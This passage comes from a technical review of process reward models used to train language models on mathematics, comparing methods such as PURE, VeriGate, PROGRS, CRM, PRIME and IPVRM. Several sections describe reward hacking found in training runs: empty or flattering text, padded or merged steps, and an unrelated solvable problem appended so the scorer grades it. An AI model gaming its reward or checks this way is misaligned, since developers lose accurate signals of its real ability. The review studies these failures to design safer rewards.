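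Scoring by the minimum instead of the sum also removes the incentive to pad a solution with extra steps. PURE, which Cheng, Qiao and colleagues introduced in *Stop Summation* (2025), credits each step with the lowest score from that step to the end of the solution. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the credits are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The weak third step lowers the credit of the steps before it but not of the one after it. Under summation the credits would be 2.9, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and the early steps would get the most credit because more steps follow them.

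Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared PURE with an ordinary PRM whose scores they summed. Without an answer checker, the policy trained with PURE averaged 42.2% over six mathematics benchmarks, and the one trained with summed scores averaged 36.9%. Answer checks alone gave 43.7%, and PURE with answer checks gave 46.7%. The two methods may have differed in more than PURE's use of a minimum, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the minimum's value. PURE's developers acknowledge that it is prone to reward hacking without an answer checker.

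### Empty text and fluent text

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score also encourages the policy to write short solutions that contain nothing to mark wrong, because a new step can lower the score or leave it unchanged but can never raise it.

*Reward Under Attack* reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, with PRM scores as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on filtered labels. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, and this PRM scores steps for correctness rather than progress.

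The other run used a small PRM from Skywork that predicts success, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, about one of the 30 problems. In this run, the policy wrote elaborate but incorrect mathematical prose.

To find out how much of the gain came from wording, the researchers had solutions to the 2025 AIME rephrased without changing the mathematics.

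| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The trained policy had apparently learned to use particular wording that the PRM overrates. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, since a PRM can also overrate wrong content that rephrasing leaves unchanged.

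These runs were a severe test. The policy was small and almost never solved such problems, so there were hardly any right solutions to reinforce, and the reward included no answer check to offset the PRM's errors. One would expect low accuracy from this policy under almost any reward, so the evidence of hacking is that the reward rose so far while accuracy stayed low.

Scoring solutions with a second PRM is another way to detect this. *VeriGate* reports that solutions from a policy trained with the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores averaged 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's. Solutions from a policy trained with VeriGate's own rule scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. The second policy was less specialised to a single scorer but no better at solving the problems, since both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this test. High-scoring wrong solutions also tended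 to have more words and steps than low-scoring ones.

### Splitting and merging steps

A policy also determines where each step begins and ends. Rahman and colleagues found that changing these boundaries alone can raise the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against the PRMs they had built from repeated verification. Their best PRM generates a rationale and a verdict for each step, then a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

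One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct and 60% to the final verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

If one step in five is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.80. Splitting each of the four correct steps into four raises the share to 16/17, or 0.94, even though the mistake remains. The splitting adds only 0.06 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when the verdicts all agree, such small differences decide which solutions it reinforces. The policy learned to spread simple additions over several steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later.

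Another rule produced the opposite behaviour, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step. The rule gave each correct step a reward of 1/K and each wrong step −1/K, where K is the number of steps. A fully correct solution therefore totals 1 at any length, but subtracting the average reward over all steps in the group favours correct solutions with fewer steps. Suppose one fully correct solution has ten steps at 0.1 each and another has a single step at 1. The average over the 11 steps is 0.18. Each of the ten steps falls 0.08 short of it, for a total of −0.82, while the single step exceeds it by 0.82. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −3.2 and +3.2 at the start of the two solutions.

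A third exploit worked even when the reward was just the final verdict. The policy attempted the question, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM graded that one instead. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. An ORM failed in the same way after 400 steps, so scoring whole solutions does not prevent the exploit.

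One simple remedy was to give a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one answer, in the required format, with no text after it. Rewards that used the step verdicts also needed a penalty related to the number of steps. One such reward cancelled the penalty on correct steps in failed solutions and the credit for wrong steps in successful ones. It gave the best results on three benchmarks, at 44.0% compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But without a step penalty, solutions kept getting longer, and the PRM missed most of the errors in long ones.

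With the format rule in place, training on the final verdict alone raised the policy's average over six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on answer checks. The lead over answer checks was 3.7 points when Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, so it doesn't depend on a few lucky answers. The PRM had twice as many parameters as the policy and had learned from the judgements of a still larger model, which may be why its verdicts improved the policy more than answer checks did. Like Setlur and colleagues' results, this counts against DeepSeek's view that hacking is inevitable, though the run covered only 17,000 problems.

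A reward that changes with the policy can be as easy to exploit as a fixed one. The researchers also tried such a reward, sampling 16 solutions per question and rewarding those that agreed with the most common answer. For about 150 steps, this worked as well as answer checks. Then accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Letting the answer checker decide

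Where an answer checker exists, it can rank right solutions above wrong ones while the PRM only refines the comparison. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, *VeriGate* trains with ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every answer is right, it makes no update. It uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. Every answer was wrong for 46% of MATH problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and for 40% after one pass of GRPO.

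For these groups, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of its solution, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

advantage of step j = (cⱼ − mean of all c) / standard deviation of all c

Here rⱼ is the PRM's score for step j and S is the number of steps. Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first solution and 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The advantages are +1.70, +0.27 and −1.01 for the first and +0.74, −0.69 and −1.01 for the second. Both opening steps score 0.9, but the first solution's opening gets more credit because the step after it scores higher.

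The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy over six benchmarks shows how much depends on the switch.

| How the PRM's scores are combined | PRM used on every question | PRM used only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all steps | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of later steps | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Answer checks alone gave 24.8%. Both rules for combining scores fell below that when the PRM was applied to every question and exceeded it when the switch was added, so the switch matters more than the choice of rule.

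The PRM's net benefit is modest. Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no PRM, reached 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate raised the average from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so one more AIME problem solved by the larger policy (6.7% to 10.0%) counts as a 50% gain.

VeriGate also relies on the PRM where it is least trustworthy, since every high-scoring solution in these groups is wrong. The method can still help if the PRM gives good early steps in failed solutions higher scores. *VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change if a trick shifts or scales all the sums for a question by the same amount. But a phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score shifts the sums by different amounts. In a ten-step solution, it adds 1.0 to the first sum and only 0.1 to the last. Longer solutions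 also tend to have larger sums, so some reward for padding remains. The switch limits the harm, because only the answers count on any question that the policy sometimes solves.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, let the PRM contribute on every question but take away the average bonus for wrong answers. Their method, PROGRS, gives each solution a process score S. It then computes

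advantage = outcome advantage + λ × S for a right answer

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × (S − average S of the wrong answers) for a wrong one

where λ sets the weight of the PRM. In one of their examples, the policy had to maximise (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) over positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, when the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was tidy and scored 0.736. The other wrong solutions were nearly as persuasive, with a group average of 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

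Under this rule, no wrong solution can overtake a right one if S lies between 0 and 1 and λ is below 2. The rewards in a group of right and wrong answers have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the outcome advantages of right and wrong solutions differ by at least 2.

PROGRS also penalises erratic scores. It divides the solution into groups of three steps and lowers each group's average according to how much its scores vary. Three steps that each score 0.7 keep their average of 0.7, while scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have their average lowered from 0.7 to 0.47.

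The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with eight solutions per problem and repeated the evaluation ten times.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks alone | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| PROGRS without subtracting the average | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for erratic scores | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 35.6% |

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average only from wrong solutions. This removes a steady push towards wrong answers, which is probably the main reason it helps. They argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, which would be true if they applied it to every solution.

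The results for a 7-billion-parameter policy were mixed. PROGRS reached 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on answer checks. On problems from the AMC, another American competition, it scored lower than that policy, at 57.0% against 66.0%. The method also has to run a PRM on every solution, and the paper's efficiency comparisons leave out this computation.

Step-GRPO belongs with these methods because its PRM stays frozen. Its rewards are "dynamic" only in how it combines the step scores.

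### Scoring the chance of a first mistake

Zhang, Shan and colleagues changed what the scorer predicts so that its scores can be added up safely. Their Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) trains a model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t makes the first fatal mistake, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

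and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)). These rewards add up to log S(T), where T is the last step, so the total for a solution is the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right.

In the Mia example, suppose the model gives h values of 0.02 and 0.03 for the two correct products and 0.94 for the wrong sum. The rewards are −0.02, −0.03 and −2.81, and their total of −2.86 corresponds to a 5.7% chance of success. Since no reward can be positive, padding can't raise the total. Ten harmless extra steps with h = 0.01 would lower it by 0.10. Writing very little isn't safe either if the model has learned to treat a solution without an answer as incorrect.

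To train the model, the researchers used Math-Shepherd's solutions, the correctness of their final answers and the position of the first wrong step. For a right solution, training minimises −log S(T). For a wrong one whose first mistake is at step z, it minimises

−log(1 − S(T)) − log[h(z) × S(z − 1)].

The first term makes the model predict failure, and the second makes it place the failure at step z.

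The second term was essential. When the researchers dropped it and trained on answer labels alone, the model's accuracy at choosing among solutions to MATH-500 problems fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128. More candidates gave it more chances to pick a wrong solution that it overrated, as in the best-of-N curve. When they also trained on mistake positions for all the wrong solutions, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. Positions for half of them worked almost as well.

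Policies trained with CRM as the reward averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks without answer checks and 49.7% with them, compared with 43.7% for a policy trained on answer checks alone. Much of this lead comes from the AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. The CRM policy trained without answer checks solved 13 of the AIME 2024 problems and the one trained with them solved 10, which suggests a lot of noise. On the three larger benchmarks, CRM without answer checks was 1.3 to 1.6 points ahead of answer checks alone.

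When the same model was used but each step was rewarded with 1 − h(t) instead of its logarithm, accuracy on MATH-500 after training was 71.4% rather than 77.8%. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores did not help. That policy also ended at 71.4%, and its solutions became very short. This may be because an ordinary PRM gives a low score to every step after a mistake. Taking the logarithm would then penalize the same mistake many times, whereas CRM is meant to penalize it once, and the policy could avoid the repeated penalties by stopping early.

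Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify their reward much as Setlur and colleagues justify their step bonuses, which don't change the best policy when added to a true reward. But when CRM runs without an answer checker, there is no true reward to add to. The policy maximises only the model's estimate of success, and it can still gain reward wherever that estimate is too high. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw no collapse from this during their training run, but one could still occur in a longer run.

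Summing raw scores, applying a PRM to every question, and rewarding 1 − h(t) each left a policy less accurate than answer checks alone. Better rules for using the same frozen scorers made the policy more accurate. Some reward hacking therefore comes from how developers use the scores, and updating the reward model during training is not the only remedy. But a better rule can't correct a wrong score, and the safest of these rules need known answers. Frozen reward models can also still fail during training, as one did in the tests of Cooper, a method that updates the reward model along with the policy.

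## Step rewards updated from final-answer labels

Correcting a PRM's mistakes throughout a training run requires labels for every new batch, and step labels are too expensive for that. An implicit PRM needs only the final-answer labels that outcome reward already requires. PRIME, which updates an implicit PRM while the policy trains, has produced more accurate policies than answer checks alone, and its PRM stayed accurate while a frozen one became less accurate. But the PRM's accuracy was measured on whole solutions, and later work disputes whether the scores for individual steps are reliable.

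### Step scores from two language models

The implicit PRM in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* consists of two copies of one language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The researchers train the other and define the reward of a solution as

reward = β × log [P(solution) under the trained model / P(solution) under the reference].

The experiments set the constant β to 0.05. The first model is trained with the same loss as an ORM, with σ(reward) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training therefore makes correct solutions more probable than they were under the reference model, and incorrect ones less probable.

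A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

reward = Σ β × log [P(token) under the trained model / P(token) under the reference].

Each term is the score for one token, and a step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. If the reference model assigns the "43" in Mia's wrong sum a probability of 0.20 and the trained model assigns it 0.02, that token scores 0.05 × log 0.1 = −0.115. A total score of 2.2 corresponds to a predicted 90% chance that the solution is right. A 400-token solution reaches that total if the trained model makes each token about 12% more probable than the reference does.

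The paper also gives a meaning to the running total at any point in a solution. Imagine averaging exp(reward/β) over every continuation that the reference could write from that point. Each exp(reward/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a complete solution. In the average, the reference's probability for the continuation cancels, and the trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. Only the ratio for the prefix remains, so

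running total = β × log [average of exp(reward/β) over the reference's continuations].

The running total is therefore a kind of expected reward, weighted towards the best continuations. It lies between the plain average, which it approaches when β is large, and the maximum, which it approaches when β is small. But this identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It links a prefix's score to the scorer's own totals for complete solutions, so the prefix score is only as good as those totals, including those for continuations that nobody sampled.

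The researchers trained the scorer on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and used it to choose among up to 64 solutions from three other models. The chosen solutions were right 48.4% of the time on average, or 50.4% when they trained the scorer by comparing pairs of right and wrong solutions. A PRM trained on sampled step labels in the style of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8%. The roughly 38-fold saving reported in the paper was in the computation needed to collect the data and train the PRM, although the abstract describes it as a saving in training data.

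The scorer is slower than an ordinary PRM because both models have to read each solution. Best-of-N took about 1.4 times as long when an 8-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, and 1.1 times as long when a 70-billion-parameter model did. Further training on sampled step labels brought no improvement (49.2% against 49.3%), though the researchers caution that those labels were noisy.

The definition also shows where unlimited training against a frozen implicit PRM would lead. Suppose the policy maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. Substituting the definition of the reward turns this objective into

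−β × KL(policy ‖ trained model),

which is highest when the policy is identical to the scorer. The researchers tested how well their scorers solve problems themselves. The model they started from solved 45.2% of MATH-500. The scorer trained with cross-entropy solved 28.6%, and the one trained on pairs, which was better at choosing solutions, solved 25.8%. A policy that fully maximised either reward would thus be worse than the model it started from. Real training stops well before that point and usually adds answer checks, but the result shows that these scorers have errors for a policy to find.

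### How PRIME trains the scorer and the policy together

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME. It starts with three copies of the initial policy, which serve as the policy, the PRM and the reference. The PRM and the reference are identical at first, so every token scores zero. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 questions.
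2. The answer checker marks each solution. In mathematics the mark is 0 or 1, and in programming it is the share of tests that the code passes.
3. A filter drops questions that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
4. The PRM and the reference read the remaining solutions, and the ratio of their probabilities gives each token's score.
5. The trainer updates the PRM by cross-entropy on the checker's marks.
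6. The trainer combines the token scores and the marks into an advantage for each token.
7. The trainer updates the policy, limiting how far any token's probability can move at once.

The advantage of token t has two parts:

advantage = Σ (score of token s − b), from s = t to the end, + (mark − average mark of the other solutions).

Here b is the average score per token in the other solutions to the same question. Suppose one of four solutions is right and we look at the last three tokens of a wrong one. The second part is 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 for each token. If the tokens score 0.03, −0.10 and 0.02, and b is −0.01, the differences are 0.04, −0.09 and 0.03. Adding the differences from each token to the end gives −0.02, −0.06 and 0.03, so the advantages are −0.35, −0.39 and −0.30. The trainer penalises the lowest-scoring token most and the token before it slightly less.

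Updating the PRM takes no further labels because step 5 uses the solutions and marks that training the policy on outcome reward already requires. It does take more computation, since the PRM is as large as the policy and has to be both run and trained. Cui and colleagues found that they could avoid running the reference model by using the probabilities the policy itself had assigned when it wrote the solutions, and training rewards were similar. They also found that recomputing the token scores after each PRM update made the PRM more accurate but left the training reward about the same.

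*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents, which act over many turns in an environment. It trains the scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task, so the only label required is which attempt was better. The paper is slightly too strict in describing PRIME as applicable only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. Cross-entropy works with any mark between 0 and 1, as PRIME's programming tasks show, but PRIME would not work directly with scores that have no fixed range.

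### PRIME against answer checks alone

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average score on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 28.8 |
| Answer checks | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
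| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 320 | 41.7 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

After 240 steps, PRIME's reported average is 4.1 points higher than that of the run with answer checks. However, the seven scores listed for that run average 38.1, not the reported 36.9, so the lead is 2.9 points if the individual scores are right. PRIME gained about 5 points on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench and nothing on AIME 2024. Adding PRIME to three other reinforcement-learning algorithms raised the average by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

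PRIME also needed only 40% of the training steps to reach the same training reward as answer checks alone, which the researchers describe as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. The saving in computing time must be smaller, because each PRIME step also runs and trains the PRM.

The longest of these runs had 592 steps, so the results don't show how an updated scorer would behave over as many steps as R1-Zero's 10,400. When Cui and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and applied PRIME directly to base models, accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the solutions had become less varied.

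### The same scorer frozen and updated

To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM, EurusPRM, on 500,000 additional solutions by Llama and Qwen models. They used it in two PRIME runs, freezing it in one and updating it in the other. A third run used ordinary PRIME, whose PRM starts as a copy of the initial policy. To measure a PRM's accuracy, they paired right and wrong solutions and checked how often the PRM gave the right one the higher total score.

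| PRM at the start | During training | PRM accuracy | Rank of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the initial policy | Updated | Rose | 1 |
| EurusPRM | Updated | Rose | 2 |
| EurusPRM | Frozen | Started high, then fell | 3 |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence for updating, because both runs started with the same PRM. Cui and colleagues attribute the frozen PRM's decline to distribution shift and over-optimisation. The policy's remaining mistakes may also have become harder to detect as it improved, but the updated PRMs got more accurate under similar conditions.

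The comparison covers only one policy, and the researchers present the results as curves without listing final scores. Falling accuracy shows that the frozen PRM became less reliable, but it does not show that the policy was exploiting the PRM. A run with a frozen PRM that started from the initial policy would add nothing, because that PRM would give every token a reward of zero and leave only the answer checks. Cui and colleagues therefore count PRIME's lead over answer checks as further evidence for updating, although that comparison also reflects the benefit of having step rewards at all.

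The first row is more surprising because a PRM that started with no training of its own led to a much better policy than one trained on 500,000 solutions, even when both were updated. Cui and colleagues suggest that a PRM trained only on the policy's own solutions suffers less from distribution shift. Another possible reason is that its scores start at zero and grow as it learns, so it has little influence while it is still inaccurate. How a developer initializes the PRM seems to matter, as well as whether they update it.

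### What the answer checker contributes

All three runs kept the answer checker in the reward, so the frozen PRM was never the only source of reward. The checker could protect against hacking both by rewarding right answers directly and by supplying the labels that correct the PRM.

The direct reward can give a wrong solution a larger advantage than a right one. In a group of four, the checker's part of the advantage is always 1.33 higher for a right solution than for a wrong one. Suppose the PRM gives a wrong solution a 90% chance of being right, for a total score of 2.2, and a right solution of the same length a 50% chance, for a total of 0. After the averages are subtracted, the PRM's part of the advantage at the first token is 2.9 higher for the wrong solution. That is more than 1.33, so the wrong solution gets the larger advantage there. PROGRS sets the weight of its PRM so that this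 can't happen.

The labels probably matter more. If the policy finds a type of wrong solution that the PRM overrates, the checker marks those solutions wrong in the same batch, and the update lowers their scores for later rounds. The policy can still exploit each new error, but only briefly. A reward updated without known answers lacks this correction. The majority-vote reward that Rahman and colleagues tried also changed with the policy, but it still collapsed.

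Cui and colleagues did not compare frozen and updated PRMs without the checker's direct reward, which would have shown how much each form of protection contributes. Updating the PRM also can't fix the checker's mistakes. A solution that reaches the right answer through a Miracle Step gets a mark of 1, so the PRM learns to score such solutions highly, however often it is updated. PRIME also can't be used for written proofs or open-ended questions unless there is another way to mark them.

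### Outcome labels fix only the total

PRIME's updates improved the accuracy of scores for whole solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that this doesn't make the token scores right. Training constrains only their sum, and many different sets of token scores have the same sum.

Suppose β = 1 and a correct solution has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference model. One scorer raises the first token's probability to 0.74 and leaves the second at 0.1. Another leaves the first at 0.1 and raises the second to 0.74.

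| Scorer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total | Predicted chance of a right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Both scorers have the same loss, so training does not favour either one, but they credit different tokens. PRIME reduces this problem by giving each token the sum of the scores from its own position onwards. The first token then gets 2 under both scorers, but the second still gets 0 under A and 2 under B.

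This is consistent with the identity behind the implicit PRM, because the identity derives the running total from the totals of every possible complete solution, while training uses only a few. The two scorers make different predictions about the missing continuations. Scorer A can give other second tokens a score of 0 too, so it predicts an 88% chance of success whatever comes next. Scorer B has put most of the available probability on one second token, so it must lower the others. If it lowers them evenly, they score −1.24, which means a 22% chance of success. Sampling a few more continuations from the first token would show which scorer is right, but implicit PRMs were meant to avoid this compute-heavy procedure. Ordinary rollouts rarely provide such a comparison, because long solutions to the same question soon diverge.

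Gao, Chen and colleagues warn that the scores may therefore reflect formatting or other patterns that merely accompany right answers. One of Cui and colleagues' own experiments is consistent with this. They used the PRM's running total to forecast the outcome and subtracted the forecast from the checker's mark, which should make training less noisy if the forecast is good. The policy averaged 36.6, barely above the 36.0 from the same basic method without a forecast. Using the token scores as rewards gave 37.8.

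### Training on every prefix

The remedy, called the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the ratio of two models' probabilities but trains it at every token. For each prefix, the model computes the average token score so far:

v(t) = (β/t) × Σ log [P(token i) under the trained model / P(token i) under the reference], for i = 1 to t.

Every prefix is labelled by whether the solution's final answer is correct, and the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all prefixes. A margin m pushes v above m in right solutions and below −m in wrong ones. Each label records whether one continuation from that prefix succeeded, which is the K/N estimate of success probability with N = 1, so a right solution may still contain wrong steps. A single label is extremely noisy, but the model can average over many similar prefixes.

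With the margin set to zero, scorers A and B now have different losses. For A, v is 2 after the first token and 1 after the second, so the average loss is 0.22. For B, v is 0 and then 1, so the average loss is 0.50. If this were the only solution, training would move the scores towards A's. But if half of the solutions that begin with the same token fail, their labels pull the first score back towards 0, and the credit moves to the second token. The data now determine where the credit goes, at least for beginnings that the model can recognise as similar.

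Gao, Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on solutions generated by fine-tuned policies. They tested the scorers on finding errors in ProcessBench solutions and on best-of-N selection.

| Base model | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
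| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |

The pattern fits the objection, because the implicit PRM is nearly as good at ranking whole solutions in most cases but worse at locating mistakes. The gap on ProcessBench shrinks from 13.7 points for the smallest model to 3.4 for the largest, so it may matter less for the model sizes that developers use. Some of the gap may also come from formatting, because steps in the training solutions were labelled by type of action and steps in ProcessBench solutions aren't. Implicit scores may be especially sensitive to such changes because they are calculated from the probabilities of exact tokens. For this reason, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* inserted separators between steps for the other PRMs it tested but not for the implicit one.

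The weight given to different prefixes also affects performance. On Qwen3-0.6B, emphasising early prefixes raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1 but lowered accuracy at choosing solutions to MATH-500 problems from 45.2% to 43.1%. Emphasising late prefixes lowered the ProcessBench score to 37.2 but raised selection accuracy on MATH-500 to 46.5%.

Even after this training, the credit for a single token remains very rough. The researchers cut solutions at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each point, and had the policy complete the solution from each token. Across 2,500 such continuations, the change a token made to the running total had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. A low correlation is expected, since a single token rarely decides the outcome and each was tested only once. The running total itself was more informative, ranking a successful continuation above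 a failed one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why prefix scores need balanced updates

IPVRM's labels depend on the policy that finishes each solution, so its scores go out of date, as sampled step labels do. Gao, Chen and colleagues therefore update the scorer on the policy's latest solutions, as PRIME does.

In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, simply updating the scorer from final-answer labels soon pushed its accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up less accurate than one trained with a frozen scorer. The researchers attribute this to imbalanced labels. If the policy solves a question 90% of the time, the scorer can do well by always predicting success, without learning to recognise failures.

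They made two corrections. The first weights each solution by how rare its outcome is for that question. With nine right solutions and one wrong one, each right solution has a weight of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9, so the two groups count equally. The second shifts the boundary between success and failure according to the question's difficulty. With either correction alone, updating worked better than freezing, and using both worked best. PRIME's question filter is also partly meant to balance the PRM's training data, which may help explain why its updates were stable.

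Gao, Chen and colleagues then compared complete training methods, all of which used an answer checker. One of them, DistRL, makes use of the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. It adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the policy chose and also of likely tokens the policy did not choose. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Policy | Before training | Answer checks alone | PRIME | IPVRM | IPVRM with DistRL |
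|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

PRIME's advantage over answer checks is much smaller here than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. It gains less than one point on the Qwen policies and does slightly worse on the Llama policies. IPVRM did better, but a comparison on Qwen3-0.6B suggests that training on prefixes was not the main reason. With DistRL and no balancing, replacing the implicit PRM with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%. Adding balancing then raised it to 16.7%, a gain nearly twice as large.

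### Step scores from a finished model

Implicit scores can also come from existing models. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has finished reinforcement learning with the model it started from. If training made a token much more probable, that token presumably tends to lead to reward. The paper defines the progress advantage as the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability after training to its probability before. Computing it takes no labels and no further training.

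The theory assumes that the finished policy is the best possible one under a KL penalty of weight β. Such a policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(advantage/β). Rearranging gives

advantage = β × log [P(token) under the finished model / P(token) under the starting model].

This holds even when the environment is partly random, but the ratio can then no longer be read as a reward, because it measures how good the agent's choices were, not how well things turned out. When a model writes a mathematical solution, its next situation is the text so far plus the new token. An agent that tries to book a flight, however, may get an error from the airline's website. Its chance of success then falls even though the attempt was sensible, and the two models' probabilities don't reflect that drop.

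The researchers tested the scores on four benchmarks in which agents use tools, shop online or serve customers. Each agent made eight attempts per task, and a scorer chose one.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a trained PRM | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

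The trained PRM was designed for reasoning problems rather than agents, so it is not a strong competitor here. The researchers also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which makes the results somewhat optimistic, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives. When they used the scores to predict whether a customer-service attempt would succeed, progress advantage did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge for three of four agents on airline tasks, but Sonnet did better for three of four on retail tasks.

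A controlled experiment with two puzzle games shows the effect of randomness. Oh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on both games, so they knew exactly which model it had started from. They then used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, the chosen attempt was successful every time. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, the score did better than a random choice but much worse than a perfect one. An attempt at FrozenLake can fail despite good moves, and the score can't detect this.

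The method also needs the right starting model. Companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their models, so the researchers usually had to use the base model. In Sokoban, this reduced the improvement over a random choice to 4.1 points. A substitute made by averaging the parameters of the base and finished models recovered about 60% of the loss. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a released model is close to the optimum that the theory assumes.

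Oh and colleagues used progress advantage to evaluate attempts, not to train a policy. As a training reward, it would be another frozen scorer. It would also do little to improve the model it came from, since maximising it from the same starting point with the same KL penalty would only reproduce that model.

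## Step rewards learned by telling correct solutions from current ones

PRIME trains its scorer to predict whether a solution is correct. A developer can also get step rewards from an answer checker by training a model to distinguish correct solutions from the policy's current ones, then rewarding the steps that are more typical of the correct ones. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called AIRL-S in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*. Their policy was more accurate than one trained with PRIME, although most of the lead comes from three problems. They also say that AIRL-S mitigates reward hacking, which is plausible, but they did not test this in their experiments.

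### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

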